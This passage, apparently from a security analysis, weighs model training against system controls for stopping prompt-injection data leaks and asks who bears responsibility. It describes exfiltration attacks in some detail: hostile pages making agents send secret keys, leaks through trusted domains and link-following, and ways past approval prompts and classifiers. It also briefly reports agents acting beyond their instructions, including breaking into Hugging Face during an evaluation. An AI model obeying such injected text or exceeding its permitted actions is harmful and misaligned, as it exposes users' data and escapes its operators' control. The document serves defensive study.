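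To separate the effect of training from that of system controls, testers should run the same attacks with every other safeguard off, and then with each one on. They should publish the average success rate, the success rate of the best single attack, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. They should also report how many ordinary tasks the model completed, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect security score. Vendors could also report how many attacks they detect in real use and how many succeed, figures that OpenAI did not include when it reported that most known attacks fail.

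If several independent teams spent months attacking a model and their best attack still succeeded less than once in 10,000 attempts, the case for relying on training would be much stronger, at least where a single failure would do limited damage. If researchers keep finding attacks that work most of the time within weeks of a model's release, developers should plan for the model to fail. Neither result would account for a tampered template unless the testers downloaded the model from the same place as its users.

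## How well system controls hold and what they cost

A control outside the model should work even when the model obeys an attacker. Supporters of training and of system controls disagree about how often such controls work in real products and whether the protection is worth the drawbacks.

### What stopped the leaks in Silent Egress

In February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay published *Silent Egress*, which measured how often a hostile web page could make an agent send out private data and which defences prevented it. Egress is traffic that leaves a network.

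Researchers built an assistant on their own computers with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They gave it a tool for making web requests and put a secret key in the model's input. The simulated user always asked for a summary of a web page, which the assistant loaded automatically. Text on the page told the assistant to send the key to the researchers' server. The researchers varied where this text appeared on the page, whether the assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the text asked for the key whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

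The agent sent data out in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). The study's headline probability of about 0.89 is the rate for pages reached through redirects. The rate for direct visits was 0.88. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the researchers' server.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received an ordinary, harmless answer. A check that read only the visible answer would have missed all these leaks, because the data went out in a tool request.

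The researchers then tested defences against the simplest attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the key | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around outside text | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of four domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
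| Filter for words associated with secrets | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The allow-list gives the clearest result. The agent tried to send the key in every run, and ordinary software blocked it each time. Thirty runs are enough because a fixed rule always treats the same forbidden address the same way. The runs did not test attackers who can receive data at a permitted address, a danger that Lan and colleagues acknowledge.

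The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. A filter that inspects requests can act only after the agent has made one, so it should not affect how often the agent tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text while the filter was active, but they describe no way for the model to detect the filter. If a filter had nothing to block, the absence of leaks is not evidence that it works. The filter for suspicious addresses also had an easy test, because its list of forbidden words included "collect", which the researchers used in their server's address.

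The setting favoured the attacker because the model was small, its instructions were minimal, and the secret was directly in its input. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. The results for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's 2026 models suggest the opposite, so the 88% is a poor guide to how a leading product would perform. The comparison between defences is more useful, because a weaker model does not weaken an allow-list.

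### How controls have failed in real products

A control can fail because a product does not implement the intended rule or because the rule itself permits a leak. Developers can fix the first problem by correcting the implementation, but the second requires a different rule.

In SearchLeak, Copilot cleaned its answer too late, after the browser had requested the image. Cleaning output is still a sound principle, and the Cloud Security Alliance notes that Microsoft has repaired the flaw.

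Other controls failed because they allowed traffic to a trusted domain that attackers could use to collect data. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a case from January 2026 involving Superhuman, an email application. Superhuman's Content Security Policy allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and collect the submissions. An injected instruction could therefore send the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman quickly fixed the flaw.

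The policy worked as written, but its principle was flawed because it treated everything at a domain as equally trustworthy, even when the service there rents or gives space to strangers. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reported the same weakness in 2025 in the short default list of servers that Claude's code sandbox could contact. The first entry on that list was one of Anthropic's own servers.

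Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar leak in September 2025 because, as Willison explains, Salesforce's policy still listed a domain that the company had allowed to expire. Researchers registered the domain and received customers' details. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on the links its agent produces.

An administrator's setting may also fail to block every way data can leave. Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across the company's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents. Administrators can turn off its web search for a whole organisation. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that this setting disabled search but not the tool that opens web pages. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo sent tickets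 and documents to an outside server without asking for approval. When the user reopened the chat, it showed only the suggested changes to the tickets.

Removing a route is one of the strongest protections available, but Atlassian had applied it to one tool and not to another. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and published its account more than two months later, when Atlassian had still not fixed it.

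Atlassian did fix a different flaw in Rovo. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how a link could put an attacker's instructions into a victim's session. Rovo's research agent could then send company data out. Varonis, which found the flaw, advised customers to disconnect services they don't use and to keep Rovo from accessing legal, financial and personnel documents. Atlassian provides no way to remove Rovo completely, so customers can't avoid the risk by uninstalling it.

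Ayush Paul found a gap in the rule governing which addresses Claude's web fetch tool could open. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2025, which Willison quotes, Claude could not open addresses it had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had fetched. A model can reveal information by choosing which of those links to open. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the links Claude opened spelled out the user's details.

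The software had enforced the rule correctly, so better programming would not have helped. Anthropic closed the gap by changing the rule, which removed a useful feature, since people normally explore a website by following links. Willison reports that Anthropic paid Paul no reward because it said it had already found the gap internally.

### False alarms, lost features and delay

An allow-list of four domains would prevent an agent from doing most web research. *Silent Egress* did not measure such losses in usefulness, and studies that have measured them report very different results.

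The automated check in Claude Code is an unusual system control because it is a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a second stage reasons about what the first flagged. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. A false alarm usually adds one retry, since the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for another approach.

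The second stage reduced false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Together, the two stages missed 17% of the real dangerous actions that agents had attempted beyond their instructions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harder test from outside the company. It used 128 deliberately varied requests, many of them ambiguous, for jobs such as clearing out old files or cancelling a task. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the risky actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some actions never reached the classifier because Claude Code automatically allows certain kinds, including edits inside the user's project. The classifier missed 70.3% of the risky actions that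 did reach it.

In Anthropic's later study with paid developers, the check blocked 89% of the commands, which were plainly dangerous. The harder test depended on what the user had meant. The check is evidently much better at recognising a destructive command than at deciding whether someone authorised it.

A fixed rule avoids that guesswork but may remove more of the product's features. GitHub's programming assistant stopped displaying images from untrusted domains, and agents running under CaMeL complete fewer tasks. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because developers must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

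Delay seems to be a smaller problem. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic expects only a small effect on speed and cost. An automated check probably saves time compared with asking a person. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although developers who chose it may already have been more productive.

### Approval by habit

Software often asks the user for approval when it can't determine whether an action is safe. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for a single action. Most of these actions are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than another request to run a command.

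Anthropic's study with paid developers gives stronger evidence that people approve commands out of habit. The developers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

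Smaller independent studies had similar results. Of 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue instead of growing trust, according to the study. A product that learned permissions from such clicks would automatically allow what a tired user had approved out of habit.

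Some approval requests also give the user too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command can look routine even when the program it runs is dangerous. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

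Fewer permission requests help only if dangerous actions still require approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut requests by 84%. The reduction is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Without a sandbox, users reduce the requests themselves by turning off permission checks, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with those checks bypassed.

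Another approach is to make each approval cover less. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, limits "Always Allow" to a boundary such as one folder. Users granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with the ordinary design. A careless click might then give the tool access to one folder instead of everything it could reach.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tied each approval to the exact effects of an action. Agents completed all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, with no false blocks and an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. CaMeL reduced task completion far more. Because the approvers were simulated, the result shows how often the design would interrupt people, but not how well they would respond. When an attacker flooded a simulated approver with requests, 45% to 60% of attacks succeeded, even with limits on the number of requests.

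### Covering every product

A control that works in one version of a product may be missing from another. Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code* (2026) reports that a link could put a prepared request in the text box of Claude's web version, where the user could read it before sending it. In the desktop application, the same kind of link submitted the request immediately. Anthropic has patched the desktop application.

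Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* showed that even the web version's review step had a flaw, because a link could add instructions that the text box didn't display, and the user would approve them unseen. Anthropic fixed this flaw too. To keep a promise such as "the user reviews every request", developers have to check what each version displays as well as whether it waits for a click. They have to check again whenever they add a feature, because a new tool can create a route that the old rule didn't cover.

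### Patches and probabilities

When Salesforce removed the expired domain from its list, it closed that route to every attacker. Retraining a model usually only makes an attack less likely to work, so fixed rules have an advantage here.

The advantage depends on someone finding and repairing the flaw. Until then, a broken allow-list lets data through every time, while a well-trained model might refuse the same attack hundreds of times before it fails. The flaw in Rovo was easy to describe but remained open for months. Users also need to receive the repair. *Even Claude agrees* reports that Anthropic fixed a hole in Claude Code's sandbox on 31 March 2026 through a publicly visible code change. Anyone running an older version would have remained exposed.

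The repeated flaws in Copilot only partly support the contrast. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak and ReLeak. It also fixed CoSnitch, another attack that needed one click on a link. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch*, Varonis reported that flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. Fame Systems says Microsoft had quietly released a partial fix in February.

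Each fix closed one path, but similar paths appeared elsewhere. One ReLeak attack used Bing after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, and another got past Copilot's sandbox. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) concludes that developers should not assume a documented block will hold.

The researchers who found EchoLeak spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to find it. They told Fortune (2025) that the vulnerability came from a fundamental design flaw in agents. If they are right, Microsoft can keep closing the routes through which data leaks without fixing the flaw that leads attackers to look for them.

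A company choosing an assistant has to treat undiscovered holes in a control as a matter of probability too, because it can't know how many remain or who will find the next one. Developers can reduce that probability in ways that don't depend on the model. For example, they can give an agent a single narrow route to the outside, which leaves them much less to check than an agent with images, links, stored files and a code interpreter.

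The contrast is weakest for controls that are themselves models, because a check that relies on judgement can make a wrong decision even when its code has no bug to fix. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic considered auto mode to be working as designed after Johann Rehberger's successful attack.

### Measurements that are still missing

Researchers could repeat *Silent Egress* with current models and let the attacker use any service on the allow-list. They should also give the agents ordinary office work during the test and count blocked legitimate requests as carefully as leaks. The results would show whether an allow-list long enough to be useful still prevents nearly every theft.

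Vendors could publish how long they take to repair each flaw and whether the same kind of flaw returns in another feature or product. The case for relying on system controls would be strong if skilled teams spent two years attacking an assistant that had few ways to send data out, and found only isolated errors that the vendor quickly repaired. A vendor's ability to patch flaws would be much less reassuring if each new feature produced another leak.

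Researchers need to test user approval over several weeks with developers working on their own projects. They could occasionally insert a harmless command that looks dangerous, and vary how often the software asks for approval and what it displays. If refusals stayed near 5% even when requests were rare and clear, vendors should stop counting a user's click as protection. If most people refused under those conditions, the problem would be the current design of the requests, which vendors could fix.

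## Who is responsible when an output does harm

When a user approves a harmful action out of habit, several other parties could also have prevented it. The model developer trained the model that proposed the action. The application builder connected the model to tools and decided where its output would go. Another company may have made the receiving software, such as the database or browser that acted on the text. The deploying organisation, often the user's employer, bought the application and chose which files and accounts to connect. One firm can fill several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, builds Copilot, runs it, and owns the search service that carried data out in SearchLeak.

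### Four tests for dividing responsibility

One way to assign responsibility is by who knows the sink, the point where a program acts on the model's output. This is usually the application builder, who wrote the code that puts an answer into a web page or a query. The model developer often can't know whether a script tag will end up in a programmer's file or in a chat page that would run it. An employer that connects its own tools to an assistant may know the sink better than the builder does.

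Another test assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose 10,000 applications display model output without escaping it, and each builder could fix this for £500. The fixes would cost £5 million and remove the flaw. A model developer might instead spend £2 million on training that prevents 99% of the damage in all 10,000 applications. If the damage would otherwise be £100 million, training is cheaper overall, at £2 million plus £1 million in remaining damage. If it would be more than £300 million, the remaining 1% exceeds £3 million and escaping is cheaper. The calculation also overstates the benefit of training, because attackers will concentrate on the attacks that still work.

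After a failure, the urgent question is who can repair the fault. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers. Customers could not have fixed it themselves, and Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* notes that they had nothing to install or configure. But being able to repair a fault is weak evidence of having caused it, because a company may have inherited the faulty code.

The last test of responsibility is who gains. A company that earns money from a risky feature can pay for the damage out of that income, and having to pay gives it a reason to reduce the risk. Almost everyone involved gains, since the model developer charges for use, the builder sells subscriptions and the employer saves staff time. The test is therefore more useful for excusing people who don't gain, such as a volunteer who gives code away.

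The tests for responsibility give different results when a model invents package names. A programmer's employer knows where the output will be used, because its own computers install the packages, and it can restrict them to an approved list. The model developer can probably find the invented names most easily, by prompting its own model. Only the registry that hosts the packages can remove a malicious one for everybody, but it may earn nothing from the model.

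The maker of the receiving software usually has a good defence. A database that deletes a table on a valid command is working as documented. The defence is weaker if the danger comes from a default setting that few people need, such as one that lets a parser load external files.

### What a vulnerability record assigns

The public vulnerability catalogue gives each flaw a CVE number and lists the affected product. For EchoLeak and SearchLeak, that product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, not the language models inside it. A CVE record is not a finding of legal fault, but customers can use it to see whose product needs a fix. It normally includes the affected versions and the first safe one, which suits a program better than a model that follows instructions in a hostile email once in 500 attempts.

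*CWE-1426*, an entry in MITRE's weakness catalogue, covers unvalidated output from generative AI. MITRE places the weakness in the product that uses the model without checking its output. One cause it lists is that developers tend to overestimate how well input filters and model alignment work. MITRE first recommends running the model's output without special privileges, though it also recommends training the model on good and bad examples.

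MITRE discourages analysts from using this entry for real vulnerabilities. Its working group published the entry quickly in 2024 and may still change it, and analysts who use it could miss an underlying ordinary flaw. MITRE directs them to older entries for command injection, code injection and improper escaping. It notes that many vulnerabilities described as prompt injection look like conventional injection flaws, except that the dangerous text comes from a model instead of directly from the attacker.

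GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three vulnerabilities that cite the entry, and each record names an application. One concerns Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot, and the other two concern Mattermost, a workplace chat program. In one Mattermost case, an AI plugin did not restrict which domains the model could contact, so a user could steal data through prompt injection. The record describes this as Mattermost's failure, and the remedy it gives is for customers to update. The other Mattermost flaw let people find out when a colleague had read a channel. This is an access-permissions fault that fits the entry badly, which supports MITRE's worry about misuse of the entry. The small total is weak evidence of how common such flaws are, because MITRE directs analysts to other entries.

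Some flaws never receive a CVE number. Researcher Aonan Guan showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak secret keys after reading hostile text in a code repository. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid him, but none issued a CVE number or a public advisory. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100 and added to its documentation. Security scanners look for CVE numbers, so a company still running an old version would probably get no warning. Without a public record, the organisation using the agent carries a risk that only the vendor and the researcher know about.

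### What developers pay researchers to report

Companies offer bug bounties to reward outsiders who report flaws. The bounty rules are a fair guide to which failures a company accepts responsibility for, although it may also fix problems that don't qualify for a reward.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that might not count as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which an outsider's text takes control of a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, but it excludes a malicious email that works 2% of the time, which could still do serious damage if an attacker sent it to enough inboxes.

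Google's bug bounty rewards for AI products depend on the effect of an attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme, announced in October 2025, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. A researcher therefore earns nothing for showing only that Gemini can be made to follow a stranger's instructions, but may earn a large reward for using the same weakness to take someone's email. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct complaints about a model's content to the feedback button in each product, so that Google's safety teams can diagnose the behaviour and train the model against it.

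Microsoft also rates prompt injection by its effect. On its published scale, an injection that leaks another user's data is "critical" if it requires no action from the victim and "important" if the victim has to click. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version, pays up to $30,000 for code injection but no more than $8,000 for manipulating the model's response. A report that qualifies for both receives the higher amount.

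In the same programme, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. This exception is odd because the programme covers other third-party components in the service, and ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft pays for flaws in outside code that affect its products. A report about the model might also not qualify for a bounty from either company, because OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents describes attacks on OpenAI's own products, and its model inside Copilot may not count as one of them.

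Microsoft leaves its customers responsible for what they build. The consumer programme excludes flaws in applications that users create. A bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran in February and March 2026, excluded badly designed agents that users had made and any flaw that Microsoft resolved by changing only its documentation.

Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code, while reports about jailbreaks and harmful content go to a separate address. The policy of 7 May 2026 sets a reward of $100 for reports that lead Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation, the same amount that Guan received. Under this policy, if a user turns on the setting that lets Claude Code edit files without asking, Anthropic holds her responsible when other software on the computer runs an edited file. The user benefits from the setting, and only she can find out what else runs on her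 machine. But many users won't know which files their programs run automatically, while Anthropic knew enough about the danger to write a rule about it.

### The image leak in Antigravity

The image leak in Antigravity, which Google at first classed as intended behaviour, predated the product. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Google had based Antigravity on Windsurf, whose code it licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Johann Rehberger had reported the same kind of leak to Windsurf in May 2025, six months before Google released Antigravity.

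Willison points out that reports of the leak no longer qualified for rewards once Google had listed it as a known issue. Another researcher then reported an injection flaw that he considered different from the listed one. According to AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), Google told him that it was expected behaviour, a known issue and outside the programme. He then published the details, because the classification had removed his main reason to keep them private until Google had a fix.

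Seven months later, a hostile web page could still make Antigravity send out a secret key through an image, as Odson and Morris (2026) showed in *Faking the Pipeline*. Their test user had told the agent to do what the page said, which is more trust than most people would give an unfamiliar website. Antigravity asked for approval, but the request described the action as harmless and did not name the command or the destination. Odson and Morris argue that vendors classify such leaks as expected behaviour partly because they assume a person will notice the danger when asked for approval.

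Google handled another Antigravity flaw differently. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security found a way past Secure Mode, a setting for cautious users. Pillar reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a reward. Perhaps Google accepts fault more readily when an attack breaks a protection that Google has promised. Two cases are too few to establish this, but under such a rule, vendors who promised less would be held responsible less often.

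All four tests point to Google as responsible for the image leak. It knew that Antigravity displayed outside images, it had already blocked them in Gemini, it controlled the code, and it gained from the product. Windsurf's developers wrote the original flaw, but Google chose to release it. Users could do little except turn features off or choose another tool.

Cursor, a rival programming tool, put more of the responsibility on users. Researchers reported that a malicious support ticket could make its agent leak a secret, and Cursor replied that users should review every MCP server they install and use only those that read trusted content. Willison considers this advice hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. A support-ticket server, for example, would be of little use if it could read only tickets from people the company already trusted.

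### Roles in the ETSI standard

ETSI, a European standards body, divides the work more formally. It published an AI security specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. On 8 December 2025 it adopted the successor, European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

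The ETSI EN 304 223 standard has 13 principles, from design to the disposal of old models and data, and each lists the groups mainly responsible. Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223* identifies these groups as developers, system operators and data custodians. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control permissions for the data it uses and keep that data accurate. The standard also recognises end-users and "affected entities", which are people or systems that an AI system may affect even if they don't use it. It mainly gives the first three groups duties towards these two.

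Developers must document their models, data and prompts, and test a system before releasing it. They supply security updates, which operators pass on to users. If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they must tell the operators, who must warn users. This duty would apply well to prompt injection, which OpenAI does not expect to solve completely. It would also require a vendor to tell customers about a known leak it has left unfixed.

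The standard's roles don't settle the dispute between training and system controls, because it classes both a company that trains a model and a company that builds an application on it as developers. It also has no separate role for the maker of a database or browser that receives the output. It divides responsibility more clearly between a vendor and its customer. An employer that connects an assistant to its payroll files is the system operator and has to consider the risks of that connection, and whoever controls access to the files is a data custodian.

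### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. Inside Privacy notes that it covers AI and other software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company and must rely on older national law.

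Suppose a woman asks an assistant on her home computer to tidy her photographs, and the application runs the model's command without checking it. The command deletes ten years of family pictures. Under the Directive, she could claim compensation from the application builder for the lost data without proving negligence. She would still have to show that the application was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but a court can presume either point in some technically complex cases. She might also obtain the builder's records, because the Directive introduces disclosure duties, which Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counts among the Directive's main changes.

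The builder could not avoid liability by blaming the model, because a manufacturer is responsible for the components in its product. The model developer might also be liable as the maker of a defective component, in which case she could claim the full amount from either company. If a hostile web page had triggered the deletion, the attacker's role would not reduce what the builder owed her.

Many of the best-known failures would fall outside the Directive, which compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost private data. It does not cover data used for professional purposes, so it would not have covered Jason Lemkin's deleted business database. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss does not qualify on its own, which excludes most thefts from mailboxes. Those cases depend mainly on data protection law and on contracts between the companies involved.

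The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make digital products secure whether or not anyone has been harmed. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements apply, they must also assess security risks, check third-party components, and provide security updates. A builder who sells a desktop agent that runs model output unchecked would struggle to meet these requirements. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act mainly covers products that customers buy or install, so many assistants that run only on a website fall outside it.

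### Proposals and a lawsuit in the United States

Members of the US Congress are considering the SAFE AI Act, which would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Congress has not passed it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

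Such a rule would give model developers a strong reason to improve training and to refuse customers who connect models to dangerous tools without protection. But it could also make a developer liable for a builder's failure to escape output, even though the developer may not know where that output goes. The rule's effect would depend heavily on who counts as a third party. If an assistant leaks its user's mailbox, the user might not count, but a colleague whose messages were in it might.

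California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### Dividing SearchLeak among several firms

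SearchLeak combined three weaknesses, and different teams at Microsoft could fix them.

| Weakness | Who could fix it | Who else could have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot treated the words in a link as its user's request | The builders of the search page | The model developer, by training the model not to put private data in image addresses |
| The browser requested an image before Copilot had cleaned the answer | The builders of the search page | The model developer, in the same way |
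| Bing fetched an outside address, and Copilot's page allowed images from Bing | Bing's engineers, or whoever wrote the page's Content Security Policy | The model developer, in the same way |

The application builder could fix the first two weaknesses by itself and could block the third by removing Bing from its list. It also knew every sink in the chain, so it bears most of the responsibility. The model developer appears in every row because a refusal would have stopped the whole chain, but training could only have made a refusal more likely.

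Responsibility was easy to assign because Microsoft owned both Copilot and Bing. Varonis sent its findings to one company, which issued a single CVE number on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web. If three firms had owned the model, the application and the search service, each could have called its own part minor. The search company might have said that an image-analysis service has to fetch images, and the model company might have said that its model followed what looked like the user's request. Only the application builder would have had the stolen email on its side of the exchange, and even it might have needed the search company's logs to learn where the data went.

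The builder should still answer first to its customers, because it chose both suppliers and could remove the search service from its list on its own. The search company should restrict the feature or warn other websites, since any site that trusts its domain may have the same gap. Contracts could require each firm to keep logs and help investigate attacks that involve more than one company. Even when one company owns the products involved, a repair may be incomplete, as the later ReLeak attack through Bing showed.

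If the application used a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, the repairs in the table would stay the same because none of them changes the model. But the model's original developer could only publish a version with better refusals, not replace the copies that builders already run. A builder would have to download the new version and test it. GCVE's *CWE 1427* recommends such testing whenever a product uses a new model or updated weights.

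ETSI counts a builder who adapts an open model as one of the model's developers. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the builder might be the only company an injured person could claim from. A firm that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services may not qualify for that exemption. If someone tampered with the copy the builder downloaded, the original developer would not be at fault, and the builder would have to explain why it did not compare the file with the published version.
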